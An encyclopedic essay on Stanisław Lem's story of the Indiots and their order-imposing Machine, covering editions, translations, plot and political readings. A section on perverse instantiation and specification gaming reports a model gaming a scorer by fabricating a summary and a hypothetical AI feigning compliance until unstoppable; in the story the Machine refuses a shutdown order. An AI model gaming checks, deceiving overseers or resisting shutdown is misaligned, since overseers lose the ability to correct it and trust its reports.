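# Lem's Indiots and the machine for perfect order

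## The author, the editions and the idea of perverse instantiation

"The Twenty-Fourth Voyage" is a satirical science fiction story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), first printed in a literary weekly at the end of December 1953. Its narrator, the space traveller Ijon Tichy, lands on a planet whose troubled people, the Indiots, have handed power to a machine meant to bring them perfect order. The Machine turns them into identical shiny discs and arranges the discs in patterns across the planet. Sixty years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "perverse instantiation" to a failure that looks much like this one, in which a machine satisfies a goal as worded but defeats its purpose.

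Lem grew up in Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine. The Nazi occupation interrupted his medical studies, and because he was Jewish he lived through it under false papers, working as a car mechanic and welder. According to the *Lem, Stanisław* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, he moved to Kraków in 1946, took his medical degree, and got into trouble over the theories of Trofim Lysenko, the biologist whose doctrines the Soviet state had adopted. His best-known novel is *Solaris* (1961). The entry divides his work between a hopeful humanism, naively utopian in the early novels, and a "black grotesque", which includes the Tichy stories.

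Lem presents those stories as found manuscripts. A fictional editor, Professor Tarantoga of the University of Fomalhaut, introduces them as extracts from a complete works of eighty-seven quarto volumes and a supplement. The Polish literary scholar Marcin Wołk (2017), in *Nie być Indiotą. O „Dziennikach gwiazdowych” Stanisława Lema* ("Not to Be an Indiot"), points out that this let Lem keep adding "newly discovered" voyages to the cycle for as long as he liked. He didn't add them in numerical order, so a voyage's number is no guide to its date. Wołk compares the cycle most closely to the philosophical tales of the Enlightenment, above all Voltaire's *Candide*, where the hero's travels are largely a pretext for making readers think about affairs at home.

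### Perverse instantiation and specification gaming

Bostrom introduced the term "perverse instantiation" in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), a book about machines that greatly outperform human minds. EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation* cites pages 120 to 122. The term describes a machine that satisfies its final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal", in the wording of Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us*. It doesn't cover a machine that simply fails at its task, or one that carries out a wicked goal exactly as its makers wished.

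The stock example is a machine told to "make us smile". Agar (2016), in *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom's perverse instantiation of that goal: "Paralyze human facial musculatures into constant beaming smiles." If the programmers forbid direct interference with the facial muscles, the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls them, as John Danaher points out in a commentary on Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). If they ask for happiness instead of smiles, it puts electrodes into the brain's pleasure centres. Danaher explains that people have filters, inborn and learned, which stop most of the possible ways of reaching a goal from occurring to them. A person asked to make others smile thinks of jokes, but a machine without those filters may find that paralysis is quicker.

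Bostrom grants that such a clever machine might know what its makers meant. But its final goal is our happiness as the code defines it, not as the programmers intended it. It would use its knowledge of their intentions only to serve that goal, for instance by pretending to behave as they wished until it was too strong for anyone to switch off. Other writers on AI risk call this the literalness problem. Danaher notes that the critic Richard Loosemore thinks the problem depends on one particular way of building AI, which nobody has to follow. Danaher also has doubts about how much one must assume to conclude that a machine would deceive its makers in this way. Agar is even less worried. He accepts that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and expects ordinary progress in AI to provide the answer.

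Bostrom lists perverse instantiation among the failures he calls malignant. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* describes these as failures that involve human extinction and allow no second try. Bostrom distinguishes perverse instantiation from two other malignant failures. In infrastructure profusion, a machine converts everything within reach into equipment for some modest goal, such as making paperclips. In mind crime, it mistreats conscious beings that exist only inside its own simulations. The line between perverse instantiation and infrastructure profusion is not sharp, and Danaher treats the second as a special form of the first.

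Specification gaming is a related term with a different history. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined it in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected about sixty examples. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it circled through the same blocks repeatedly and never finished the race.

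The machine that freezes faces would fit this definition too, and perverse instantiation can fairly be seen as the most powerful and least reversible form of specification gaming. But Bostrom was reasoning about a hypothetical agent with a final goal and the power to impose it on everyone, whereas Krakovna and colleagues were describing things that trained programs had already done. Whoever ran the Lego experiment could rewrite the reward and start again. Krakovna and colleagues even count such behaviour as a good sign in one respect, since an algorithm that finds a loophole is good at optimising and the fault lies in the task as written.

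Later work ties the term even more closely to a score. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. The definition does not require harm or a final goal. They tested leading language models in eight settings and found that, in most of them, every model gamed its task at least some of the time. In one setting, a model had to summarise a set of articles, one of which was an empty file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary for the empty file.

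### The Polish printings

The term "perverse instantiation" has a fixed page reference in Bostrom's book. Lem's story is harder to locate because its number has changed and it is missing from both one Polish edition and the English book whose title suggests it would be included.

| Year | Publication | The story there |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 | *Życie Literackie*, issue of 27 December to 3 January | "Podróż dwudziesta trzecia" (Twenty-Third Voyage) |
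| 1954 | *Sezam i inne opowiadania* | "Podróż dwudziesta czwarta" (Twenty-Fourth Voyage) |
| 1957 | *Dzienniki gwiazdowe*, first separate edition | Twenty-Fourth Voyage |
| 1970 | *Other Worlds, Other Seas*, edited by Darko Suvin | "The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy" |
| 1976 | *Dzienniki gwiazdowe*, Warsaw edition | Absent |
| 1976 | *The Star Diaries*, translated by Michael Kandel | Absent |
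| 1982 | *Memoirs of a Space Traveler* | "The Twenty-Fourth Voyage" |
| 2020 | *Memoirs of a Space Traveler*, MIT Press reissue | "The Twenty-Fourth Voyage" |

The weekly *Życie Literackie* ("Literary Life") first printed the story under the title *Powiastki galaktyczne* ("Galactic Tales"), with a long subtitle in which Tichy is already a celebrated traveller among the stars and the voyage is his twenty-third. Lem renumbered it for the book, so a reader who looks up the twenty-third voyage in a modern edition will find a different story, about a tiny planet whose inhabitants save room by having themselves stored as atomic dust.

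Wołk found very few changes between the magazine and book versions. Apart from spelling, the only changes are in the ending. In the magazine, Tichy says nothing to the Machine before he escapes. He only thinks that the affair is none of his business and that he is, after all, not an Indiot. In the book, he speaks to the Machine. Tichy is more indifferent in the magazine version, so anyone who quotes the last lines should say which version they come from.

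Wołk's article dates the magazine issue inconsistently. The body text gives 27 December 1953 to 3 January 1954, but a footnote cites number 52 of 1954, page 7. 27 December was the fifty-second Sunday of 1953, which is when a weekly's number 52 should appear. Number 52 of 1954 would have come out at the end of December 1954, nine months after *Sezam* went to the typesetters on 19 March, so it could hardly have been the story's first appearance. Wołk also observes that the last digit of the original voyage number, twenty-three, matched that of the year of publication, which fits 1953 but not 1954. The correct reference is therefore almost certainly *Życie Literackie* 1953, no. 52, p. 7, and the masthead of a surviving copy would settle the question.

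*Sezam i inne opowiadania* ("Sesame and Other Stories"), published by Iskry in Warsaw in 1954, was the first book to contain any of Tichy's voyages. Iskry brought out the first separate *Dzienniki gwiazdowe* ("Star Diaries") in January 1957, and larger editions followed over the next two decades. The most common mistake about the story's age comes from applying the collection's date, 1957, to everything in it. Publishers Weekly's review of *Memoirs of a Space Traveler* (2020) calls the contents "first published in 1957", which is more than three years too late for "The Twenty-Fourth Voyage" and fourteen years too early for "The Eighteenth Voyage", which opens the volume. Telltale Books' bibliographic page, *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy*, makes a smaller error by listing *Sezam* as the first publication, which overlooks the earlier magazine publication.

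The Warsaw edition of 1976 left out two voyages, the Twelfth and the Twenty-Fourth. Its opening note, signed by the fictional Professor Tarantoga, apologises to readers and explains that a nickel-manganese meteorite from the Leonid swarm smashed the set type during the printers' breakfast break. Wołk thinks it improbable that the meteorite stands for the censor, chiefly because hints about censorship were unprintable in Poland at the time. The edition also dropped a companion cycle, *Ze wspomnień Ijona Tichego* ("From the Memoirs of Ijon Tichy"), an omission Tarantoga blames on a stocktaking. Wołk sees nothing in that cycle that could have troubled a censor. Still, Wołk has the impression that Lem was blaming somebody outside, perhaps an official body and perhaps only the publisher. The cause is unknown, and the evidence does not establish that the authorities banned the story in 1976.

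The omission applied only to that edition. Wołk quotes passages from pages 297 to 303 of a 2001 Kraków edition that includes the story. Lem had made an earlier, unrelated cut in 1961, when he dropped "The Twenty-Sixth and Last Voyage". Tarantoga declared that voyage a forgery, and Wołk thinks Lem had come to find it too crudely anti-American.

### The English versions and the name "Indiots"

The story first appeared in English in *Other Worlds, Other Seas: Science-Fiction Stories from Socialist Countries*, an anthology edited by the critic Darko Suvin. Author Wars' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy* lists the Random House hardcover of 1970, and Joyner Library's record of *Other worlds, other seas* describes the Berkley paperback of 1972. Searches can miss this version because its title uses "Journey" instead of "Voyage" and spells the hero's first name "Ion" instead of "Ijon".

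Next came Michael Kandel's *The Star Diaries* (1976), which omits the Twenty-Fourth Voyage. Kandel translated twelve voyages, and his sequence goes from the Twenty-Third straight to the Twenty-Fifth. Readers may assume the voyage is there because the book takes its title from *Dzienniki gwiazdowe*, the Polish collection that normally includes it. The defective Polish edition also appeared in 1976, which makes confusion more likely.

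The missing Twenty-Fourth Voyage came out in English in 1982, when Harcourt Brace Jovanovich of New York published a translation by Joel Stern and Maria Swiecicka-Ziemianek under the title *Memoirs of a Space Traveler: Further Reminiscences of Ijon Tichy*. This is the translation to cite. MIT Press reissued the book in 2020 with Antonia Lloyd-Jones as a third translator. Publishers Weekly counts six stories in the reissue and names "Professor A. Dońda" as the last. The 1982 volume had five pieces, counting the "Further Reminiscences" as one, and didn't include "Dońda". The count of six is therefore consistent with the reissue keeping all five, including the Twenty-Fourth Voyage, and adding "Dońda".

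The 1982 translation calls the people of the planet "Phools". A publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's mentions "a galactic society of Phools" under a governing body called the Plenum Moronicum, though it also wrongly describes the book as a sequel to *Return from the Stars*, a separate novel in which Tichy doesn't appear. Telltale Books gives "Phools" as an alternative title for the story. Lem's Polish word is *Indioci*, which is *idioci* ("idiots") with an n added. "Indiots" reproduces that joke exactly, while "Phools" replaces it with a misspelling of "fools". No English edition is known to print "Indiots". The translation in Suvin's anthology might, but catalogue records give only its title, so someone would have to check the book. Until then, "Indiots" is best treated as a rendering of the Polish, and quotations from the 1982 text should keep "Phools".

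The Machine's full name in Polish is *Dobrowolny Upowszechniacz Porządku Absolutnego*, roughly "Voluntary Disseminator of Absolute Order". Its initials spell *dupa*, a coarse word for the backside, a joke lost in English. The Machine builds the Indiots a *Tęczowy Dworzec*, here translated as the Rainbow Palace, although *dworzec* means a railway station in everyday modern Polish. The older sense of a grand residence survives in the related Russian word *dvorets*, "palace", which Polish readers in 1953 had particular reason to know.

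## What the Indiots ask for and what the Machine does

Tichy sees the result before he learns the cause. On the 1,006th day after leaving the Nereid nebula, he notices a spot on his rocket's screen and polishes it for four hours before realising that it is a planet. Geometric figures cover its continents. He lands in a desert and finds that the figures consist of hard, shiny discs, no more than half a metre across, lying at regular intervals in long rows. He flies low along the rows and comes upon three large, beautiful cities. He lands in the main square of one and finds nobody there and no sign of war or natural disaster.

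Towards noon Tichy reaches a stony plateau and a palace so bright that it looks carved from one enormous diamond. A few creatures are milling about at the foot of its marble staircase. From a distance they look human, but each has a mouth in the middle of its forehead and ten eyes across its cheeks. They are too busy gazing at themselves in diamond mirrors on the bottom step to answer him, and he has to shake one by the shoulder. Eventually he persuades one to sit down and explain. He is delighted with his choice, because all ten eyes shine with exceptional intelligence. Nearly everything the reader learns about the Machine comes from this Indiot, who admires it.

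### Hunger beside full warehouses

The Indiots had three classes, for which Lem invents comic names. Priests meditated on the god who had made the planet and its people. Notables set the taxes, taught the law and owned the factories. Labourers worked in the factories. According to the Indiot, everyone lived in harmony, and inventors kept improving the machinery until one machine with a few attendants could do the work of a hundred labourers. Then a brilliant constructor built New Machines that needed no attendants. As the factories installed them, the labourers lost their jobs and began to starve.

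Tichy asks what happened to the factories' profits. The Indiot says they went to the notables, as the rightful owners. Tichy suggests that common ownership of the factories would have made the New Machines a blessing for everyone. The Indiot trembles, shuts all ten eyes and checks whether his companions have overheard. He explains that such talk is criminal heresy, because the planet's supreme law is the principle of free civic initiative. Nobody may force a citizen to do anything, or even suggest it to him against his wishes. The notables wished to keep their factories, so he says taking them away would have been a monstrous violation of liberty.

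Tichy objects that the labourers surely did not go without food by choice. The Indiot concedes with a sigh that the law lets citizens do as they like with their property but does not specify how they are to get any. The labourers were as free as before, but they died in great numbers while the New Machines went on producing cheap goods and excellent food that nobody could buy.

The governing council, called the Plenum Moronicum in the English translation, consisted of priests and notables only. It debated the crisis for a whole year and dealt with three proposals:

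- An expert on the nature of Indiot law wanted to strip the constructor of his golden laurel crown and nine of his ten eyes. The priests pleaded for mercy. The council then spent four months on whether inventing the New Machines had been illegal, until a fire in the archives destroyed the minutes. No member could remember which side he had been on, so the matter lapsed.
- A joint commission begged the notables to stop installing the New Machines. They replied that the machines were cheaper and faster than labourers, and that it was their dearest wish to carry on.
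- A bill would have made the factory owners hand over a fixed share of their profits to the labourers. It failed because the senior priest, Nolab, objected that giving people the means to live would degrade their souls.

Either of the last two measures might have ended the hunger, and the council had the authority to pass the bill. Nobody proposed common ownership. By now the goods had burst the warehouse walls and spilled onto the ground, and hungry crowds were shouting threats nearby. The priests told the crowds that protest was rebellion against the state and its god, and that bodily suffering lifted the soul towards a heavenly reward. When this failed to calm anyone, the council posted armed guards.

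### The commission

The council sent for the constructor only then, and described a revolt to him. It said the labourers had taken up criminal ideas and meant to overthrow the nation's splendid liberties, and that it lacked the strength to put them down. The councillors reasoned that even the best Indiot has feelings, wavers and makes mistakes, and so ought not to decide so grave a matter. They gave the constructor six months to build a governing machine that was strictly logical, perfectly objective and immune to sentiment and fear. They would then hand over to it the power they had grown too tired to wield.

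The constructor asked what principle the Machine should act on. The council answered that it must of course be free civic initiative. The Machine would have no right to command citizens or forbid them anything. It could change the conditions of their lives only by proposing a range of options from which they could choose freely.

The constructor pointed out that this specified how the Machine should act but not what it should achieve. The council replied that chaos threatened the state and disobedience was spreading. It therefore wanted the Machine to establish the supreme rule of law on the planet, and to introduce, strengthen and make permanent a perfect and absolute order. The constructor promised them a Voluntary Disseminator of Absolute Order. "Voluntary" refers to the limit on the Machine's methods, and "Absolute Order" to its goal.

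As the constructor was leaving, one of the notables added a last requirement. The Machine should work pleasantly as well as perfectly, so that its actions gave people agreeable sensations and satisfied even the most refined aesthetic taste. The constructor bowed and went out without a word.

The constructor asked two good questions but no others, and nobody had told him what "order" meant. The councillors were thinking of obedient labourers, but the goal as they worded it applied to the planet and mentioned neither labourers nor obedience to the council. They didn't say that the Indiots had to survive or keep their bodies. They required the Machine to make proposals, but not to explain what accepting one would involve. They set no end date for its rule and kept no means of switching it off.

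The council doesn't ask the Machine to relieve hunger or unemployment either. Wikiwand's *The Star Diaries* gives the Machine two purposes, to establish planetary harmony and to "avoid mass unemployment", but the second is a mistake. Unemployment sets off the crisis, but the council had just turned down a plan to feed the unemployed when it commissioned the Machine.

### The Rainbow Palace

The constructor and a large team of assistants finished the Machine, an enormous jumble of steel cylinders with something trembling and burning inside. Its launch was a national holiday. The most senior priest blessed it and the council gave it absolute power over the country, although the commission had denied it even the right to issue orders. The Machine let out a long whistle and began its work.

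For a week it ran day and night, shaking the ground for two hundred kilometres around. Then hatches opened in the cylinders and a multitude of small black automata came out, waddling like ducks. They spread to the most remote parts of the planet, asked politely for goods at the warehouses and paid without complaint. Within another week they had bought everything. They wore the brocades and satins, greased their axles with beauty cream, smoked the tobacco and wept synthetic tears over the sad parts of the books. They also ate the sweets, though they ran on electricity and got no nourishment from them.

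This got rid of the glut and made the notables richer, but the labourers were as hungry as before and talked more violently than ever. The notables sat on the council and could have raised the alarm there, but had no reason to complain. They agreed that the constructor had made them a marvellous machine and waited hopefully for its next step.

In the Polish passage that Wołk quotes, the Machine next collects great stocks of marble, alabaster, granite and rock crystal, along with lumps of copper, sacks of gold and silver, and slabs of jasper. Then, rattling and smoking horribly, it builds the Rainbow Palace. The walls split the sunlight into colours, and scales of gold cover the roof. Pilgrims come from all over the planet to see it. When they have filled the surrounding plain, the Machine opens its steel mouth and announces that on the first of a certain month it will open the jasper gates.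 Any Indiot, high-born or humble, can then go in if he wishes and enjoy everything that awaits him there.

The council had asked for a range of possibilities, but the Machine offered only one. People could accept or refuse it, though the Machine didn't tell them what was inside.

On the appointed morning silver trumpets sounded and the gates opened. For fifteen days the crowd poured in, in a stream three times as wide as the highway between the planet's two capitals. Automata moved among those waiting with cold drinks and trays of food that never ran out, which must have been the labourers' first decent meal in a long while. Millions went into the Palace and nobody came out. A few people wondered aloud how one building could hold so many, but hardly anyone heard them over the military bands. Each Indiot in the queue could have stayed outside, but they had no idea what they were agreeing to,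 and the food and music discouraged them from asking.

When only a few hundred people were left on the staircase, someone screamed over the drums that the Palace was a trap and that everyone should run. They ran, and nobody tried to stop them. The following night some brave labourers crept up to the building and saw the rear wall slowly open and a mass of gleaming discs tumble out. The black automata carried the discs into the fields and laid them out in patterns. Lem never says what became of the labourers or the people who fled.

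### The council confronts the Machine

The councillors were still alive because they disliked mixing with the common people and had not yet visited the Palace. They summoned the constructor to account for himself, but his son came instead, rolling a large transparent disc in front of him. The councillors cursed the constructor and demanded to know what the Machine had done with the missing people. The son answered angrily that his father had followed their instructions exactly and had known no more than they did about what the Machine would do. His father had proved this, he said, by being among the first to enter the Palace. When they asked where the constructor was now, the son pointed to the disc, which was what the Machine had made of his father, and rolled it out of the room.

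The one person who might have known how to alter the Machine had been among the first to enter it. The councillors were frightened, but they persuaded themselves that it would never dare to harm people of their importance. They sang the national anthem to keep their spirits up and marched out to confront it. The senior notable accused it of deceiving them and breaking the law, and ordered it to shut down its boilers at once.

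The Machine stopped work and, after a long silence, declined. It said that it ruled the Indiots and that they had put it in power themselves. They had asked for order and were now obstructing it. The Machine added that the Palace had stood empty for three days, which was holding up the job, and that it would not rest until it had finished.

The council asked the Machine what order it meant. The Machine told them to look at their own bodies, which had limbs sticking out in all directions and were tall or short, thin or fat. It said they moved about chaotically, stopped for no reason to stare at flowers and clouds, and wandered aimlessly in the woods, with no mathematical harmony in any of it. The Machine turned these feeble bodies into solid, handsome, lasting shapes and arranged them in symmetrical patterns that were pleasant to look at.

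The councillors cried out that the Machine was trampling on their laws and killing them. It made a scornful grinding noise and replied that it respected their laws and liberties completely and had used no force. Anyone who didn't want to enter the Palace had stayed out, and those who went in had done so on their private initiative. It had reworked them so well that it could guarantee them for centuries.

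The councillors could still have withdrawn the authority they had given the Machine, or called on whoever was left to resist. Instead, they conferred in whispers and decided that the Machine was right about the law and that things were not as bad as they had seemed. They reasoned that they would never have committed such a crime themselves, but the responsibility lay wholly with the Machine, and it had swallowed up great numbers of dangerous labourers. They concluded that the surviving priests and notables could live in peace, provided they kept away from the Palace.

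### The black automata

They had turned to go when the Machine spoke again. It said that it had to complete its work, but that it would not urge or persuade anyone, and they would keep their full freedom of initiative. It then made an offer, which Wołk quotes. Any of them who wanted a neighbour, brother, acquaintance or other fellow creature to rise to the level of "Circular Order" had only to summon the black automata, which would appear at once and, on his orders, take that person to the Rainbow Palace.

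Until then every Indiot had walked through the gates voluntarily. Now the free choice belonged to whoever made the call, and the person the automata came for had no say. No councillor objected on this ground. They only glanced sideways at one another. Nolab, his voice shaking, argued that turning everybody into discs was a matter for their god, whose will took a long time to discover, and he asked for a postponement of seventy years. The Machine refused. It already had a detailed plan for what it would do after transforming the last Indiot, and it thought the god would probably like the result. It had not met the god personally, and it asked whether they could bring him to the Palace too.

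By then the councillors had fled. Each shut himself up at home, thought about who might bear him a grudge, and grew more convinced that he would be safe only if he called the automata first. That night they leaned out of their windows and screamed for the automata, whose iron footsteps filled the streets. Sons sent their parents to the Palace, and grandfathers sent their grandchildren. The automata would have had nobody to fetch if everyone had kept silent, but no one could count on the others to do so. In a single night, several thousand priests and notables were reduced to the handful Tichy has found on the steps. His informant must therefore belong to one of the two classes that governed the planet and commissioned the Machine.

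At noon the next day the Machine itself called a halt. It told the survivors to restrain their zeal, because it had used up its prepared designs and needed time to think of new ones. It said it would close the gates for a short while, and afterwards they could go on exercising their free will. By the Indiot's account, only about three weeks had passed since the gates first opened. This was two days before Tichy landed, and the survivors have been waiting on the steps ever since.

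Horrified, Tichy asks why they never rebelled against the monster and why they let it force them. The Indiot jumps up, furious at the word "force". He says the Machine respects free initiative and has done the Indiots great service, since there can be no injustice where the law proclaims supreme freedom. He is arguing that nobody would prefer to have his liberty curtailed when the jasper door starts to creak open and he breaks off. The others all rush up the stairs. Tichy calls after him, but he shouts that he has no time and strides inside.

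A blurb on PaperBackSwap for the English edition describes the Phools as "docilely cooperating in their own destruction". That suits this last group, who go in knowing exactly what the Palace does. It is less fair to the labourers, who threatened revolt while starving, and to the millions who entered without knowing.

### The two endings

Tichy watches a column of automata go round to the back of the Palace and open a small door. A row of discs drops out, shining in the sun, and the automata roll them to a nearby meadow to complete an unfinished figure. The gates are still wide open. Tichy takes a few steps forward to look inside and feels a nasty shiver.

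In the book version, the Machine opens its metal lips and invites Tichy in. He answers that he is not an Indiot, runs to his rocket and within a minute is flying away at top speed. In the magazine version he only thinks his last comment, which Wołk quotes from the 1953 text: "To nie moja rzecz – pomyślałem – nie jestem przecież Indjotą", or "It's no business of mine, I thought; after all, I'm not an Indiot." Lem kept only the second half of that sentence for the book, so the remark that had excused Tichy from caring about the Indiots became his reason for refusing to join them.

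## What Lem was satirising

Lem published the story nine months after Stalin's death, in a country where the state censored every book. A Polish writer could mock capitalism freely but could not openly mock Soviet communism. It is therefore hard to settle what he was satirising, since the most obvious reading, that the target is capitalism, is also the one he needed the censors to accept.

### Capitalism and the censors of 1954

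The first half of the story, with its starving labourers and full warehouses, closely follows the Marxist account of a capitalist crisis. Tichy even suggests the communist remedy, common ownership of the factories.

The censors were happy with all this. Budrowska, a historian of Polish censorship, prints long extracts from their three favourable reports on *Sezam i inne opowiadania*, the 1954 book that included the story. The censorship office recommended a print run of 20,000. One censor, Figlewska, noticed allusions to the USA and to religious fanaticism. Another, Burczyn, praised the book as an attack on America's ruling classes. He doesn't name the story of the Indiots, but he must mean it when he describes an allegory of capitalism on a planet ruled by machines, "above all consuming the working people while turning them into schemata". The third censor also found a critique of capitalism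 and was uneasy only about "Topolny i Czwartek" ("Topolny and Czwartek"), a story about Polish nuclear scientists, some of whom seemed too respectful of Western science.

Wołk is astonished that three censors could miss so much. He adds that they raised no objections and classed the book as reading for the young, but Budrowska's extracts qualify both points. Figlewska asked for one change, on page 135, without recording what it was. Only she and Burczyn mention young readers, and Burczyn expected adults to enjoy the book too. The censors may also have noticed more than they put in their reports, since a censor who spotted an allusion to Stalinism but wanted to pass the book had good reason not to mention it.

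Publishers could also use an anti-Western reading. Rajch (2024), in *Literatura science fiction Stanisława Lema a cenzura literacka w NRD*, describes how the East German firm Volk und Welt applied in 1960 to print the *Star Diaries*. The firm told the authorities that Lem ridiculed the Vatican and exposed the nonsense of American nuclear strategy, and it received its permit in under three weeks. It was describing the collection in general, not the Indiots in particular, and it was trying to get the book into print.

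Burczyn's reading explains the story's crisis better than its remedy. The Machine turns owners and priests into discs along with the labourers, and once its automata buy the unsold goods, profit plays no further part in the plot. Lem could have ended an attack on capitalism with the famine or a revolution. Instead he introduced a ruler that promises perfect order, and most of the horror follows.

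Gajewska (2014) argues in *Parodie, pastisze i recykling w prozie Stanisława Lema* that Lem aimed the whole of *Sezam* at both superpowers. In her view, he followed the conventions of anti-American fiction so exactly that he turned them into parody. One of his Polish scientists remarks on the monstrous censorship that Americans have to put up with. In "Electronic Subversive Ideas Detector", Professor Coleman presents a machine that uses 3,265 questions to detect disloyal thoughts in American citizens. At the banquet afterwards, the guests talk about colleagues ruined by anonymous accusations. Coleman gets drunk and wakes up in prison, where the machine starts to interrogate him.

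Polish readers may well have recognised their own country in that banquet. But if every attack on America counts as a hidden attack on the Soviet Union, no anti-American story could be evidence against Gajewska's view. Wołk also points out that Gajewska bases her political reading on the book's other stories, not on the Tichy voyages, so a political reading of the Indiots needs separate evidence.

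### Wołk's case for Stalinism

Wołk thinks the story contains plain allusions to communist ideology, propaganda and terror. He gives his evidence briefly, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

Wołk begins with two slogans, the "new man" and "perfect order". The second is almost word for word in the story, where the council asks for a perfect and absolute order. The first is how Wołk describes what the Machine does when it replaces untidy bodies with improved ones. Lem certainly had the phrase in mind at the time, because Gajewska quotes it from "Topolny i Czwartek", where he applies it to the hero. Yet the people who ask for order are priests and factory owners who want to put down a revolt, and only the Machine wants to remake anyone. The slogans are fair evidence that Lem was thinking of communist language, although the characters who use it belong to classes that communists opposed.

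The denunciations are Wołk's best evidence. A story about unemployment wouldn't need the night when frightened Indiots call the black automata to come for their own relatives. Anyone who had lived through the Stalinist years in Poland would have found that scene familiar. Lem's banquet scene also places anonymous accusations in America, so denunciation isn't exclusively Soviet, which may be why the denunciations got past the censors.

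Wołk also connects the Rainbow Palace with the Palace of Culture and Science, a Soviet gift then under construction in central Warsaw. Its Polish name uses the word *pałac*, but its Russian name begins with *dvorets*, which sounds very like Lem's *Dworzec*. The Machine's stocks of marble, alabaster and gold add to the resemblance. Gajewska notes that "Topolny i Czwartek" shows the Warsaw palace already standing, although it was not finished until July 1955, so Lem was thinking about it around the time he put the book together. The allusion is likely, although jewelled palaces are common in fairy tales and an old-fashioned word suits Tichy's manner.

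The Machine's rude initials are weaker evidence of Lem's target. The joke insults a ruler but doesn't identify which one. Wołk adds "D.U.P.A." in brackets only to identify the Machine in a quotation, and builds no argument on it. Lem also liked acronyms, and used another, SEZAM, for the computer in the title story. Gajewska compares it with the real American ENIAC.

Wołk finds it significant that *Sezam* went to the typesetters on 19 March 1954, almost exactly a year after Stalin's funeral. But he also points out that the story had already appeared in December, so we can't infer anything about what Lem meant by it from the March date. Such coincidences are easy to find, and nobody would read a message into the fact that Figlewska and Burczyn both dated their reports 5 March 1954, the first anniversary of Stalin's death.

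The voyage number is even weaker evidence. Wołk suggests that the final 3 of the original number, which matches the last digit of 1953, should "perhaps" be read as a hint that the story was topical. But only one digit matches, and Lem dropped the number when the story went into the book. Even if he intended the match, it would show that he had current affairs in mind, but not whose affairs they were.

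A play that Wołk mentions in a footnote is more useful than either date. Lem wrote *Korzenie* ("Roots"), a satire on Stalinism that stayed unpublished in his lifetime. According to Gajewska, it openly mocks Soviet industrial espionage, with an agent sent to America to spy on imperialist methods of making pickled soda. Lem's wife Barbara dated it to the 1940s. Wołk suspects that it is later, because the characters' names imitate a Russian novel that came out in Polish only in 1953, and because Barbara didn't meet Lem until 1949 or 1950. The date is uncertain, since Lem might have read the novel earlier in Russian. If Wołk is right, Lem was mocking Stalinism in private at about the time he wrote of the Indiots. Either way, the play shows that Lem wrote such satire, which makes Wołk's reading of the story more plausible.

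Wołk quotes no statement by Lem about the Indiots, but Lem's later decisions about the stories in *Sezam* offer a little indirect evidence. He allowed only the Tichy voyages to be reprinted, because he thought the other stories were didactic, badly written and too entangled in socialist realism, the official literary style of the Stalin years. He later removed the crudely anti-American Twenty-Sixth Voyage from the cycle but kept the Twenty-Fourth. He evidently thought it was worth more than the propaganda of its period, though this doesn't show what he was satirising in it.

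Lem was sometimes willing to explain a Tichy story. In notes from August 1979, printed with the *Article Abstracts on Stanislaw Lem* (1986), he said the one he was then writing would be partly an allegory of the East-West conflict. Two weeks later he admitted he had never told the truth to people who asked how his stories came about, because he didn't know himself. Given that admission, a remark by Lem about the Indiots would be valuable if one turned up, but it might not settle what he was satirising.

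### Utopian reason

In *Science fiction a polityka* (1983), the Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski, who edited Lem's collected works, calls the story an allegory but doubts that it has a single target. He says it looked anti-Western next to the anti-American stories in *Sezam*, but readers who know Lem's later work tend to see it as a text of the "thaw", the loosening of controls after Stalin's death. He thinks it is aimed at any ideology that tries to arrange people's lives from above while ignoring the complexity of society and the simplest rules of morality.

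Censorship was still in force in Poland in 1983, so Jarzębski may have had his own reasons for putting this broadly. But his reading has an advantage over the other two, because it covers both halves of the plot. The council lets labourers starve rather than break the principle of free civic initiative. The Machine then turns the population into discs for the sake of geometry, and claims to be following the same principle. In both cases someone keeps following a rule long after it has become absurd. Lem could therefore attack the dogmas of both the capitalist West and the Stalinist East in one story.

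An abstract by Jarzębski among the *Article Abstracts on Stanislaw Lem* goes further and gives all of the *Star Diaries* a common theme, "the presumptuousness of the intellect". He names two main targets: positivism, roughly the belief that scientific method can settle every real question, and Hegelianism, which treats history as the working out of a rational necessity. Marx took much from Hegel, so this reading is compatible with Wołk's. Jarzębski says Lem opposes both by holding that chance and error are a necessary part of the order of things. The Machine objects to this when it complains that the Indiots stop for no reason to look at flowers and clouds. Still, Jarzębski is summing up a cycle that Lem wrote over several decades, and its fullest statement of the theme, the Twenty-First Voyage, came much later than the Indiots.

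In 1953 Lem had a utopia of his own to satirise. At the end of that year the magazine *Przekrój* began to serialise *The Magellanic Cloud*, his novel about a happy communist Earth more than a thousand years in the future. Readers could find Lem's ideal society in one magazine and the Indiots in another in the same holiday season. In an earlier essay, *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, Jarzębski (1977) suggests that the *Star Diaries* contain a covert argument with the solemn tone of Lem's early novels. He calls the fate of the Indiots political satire there too, but doesn't say what it satirises.

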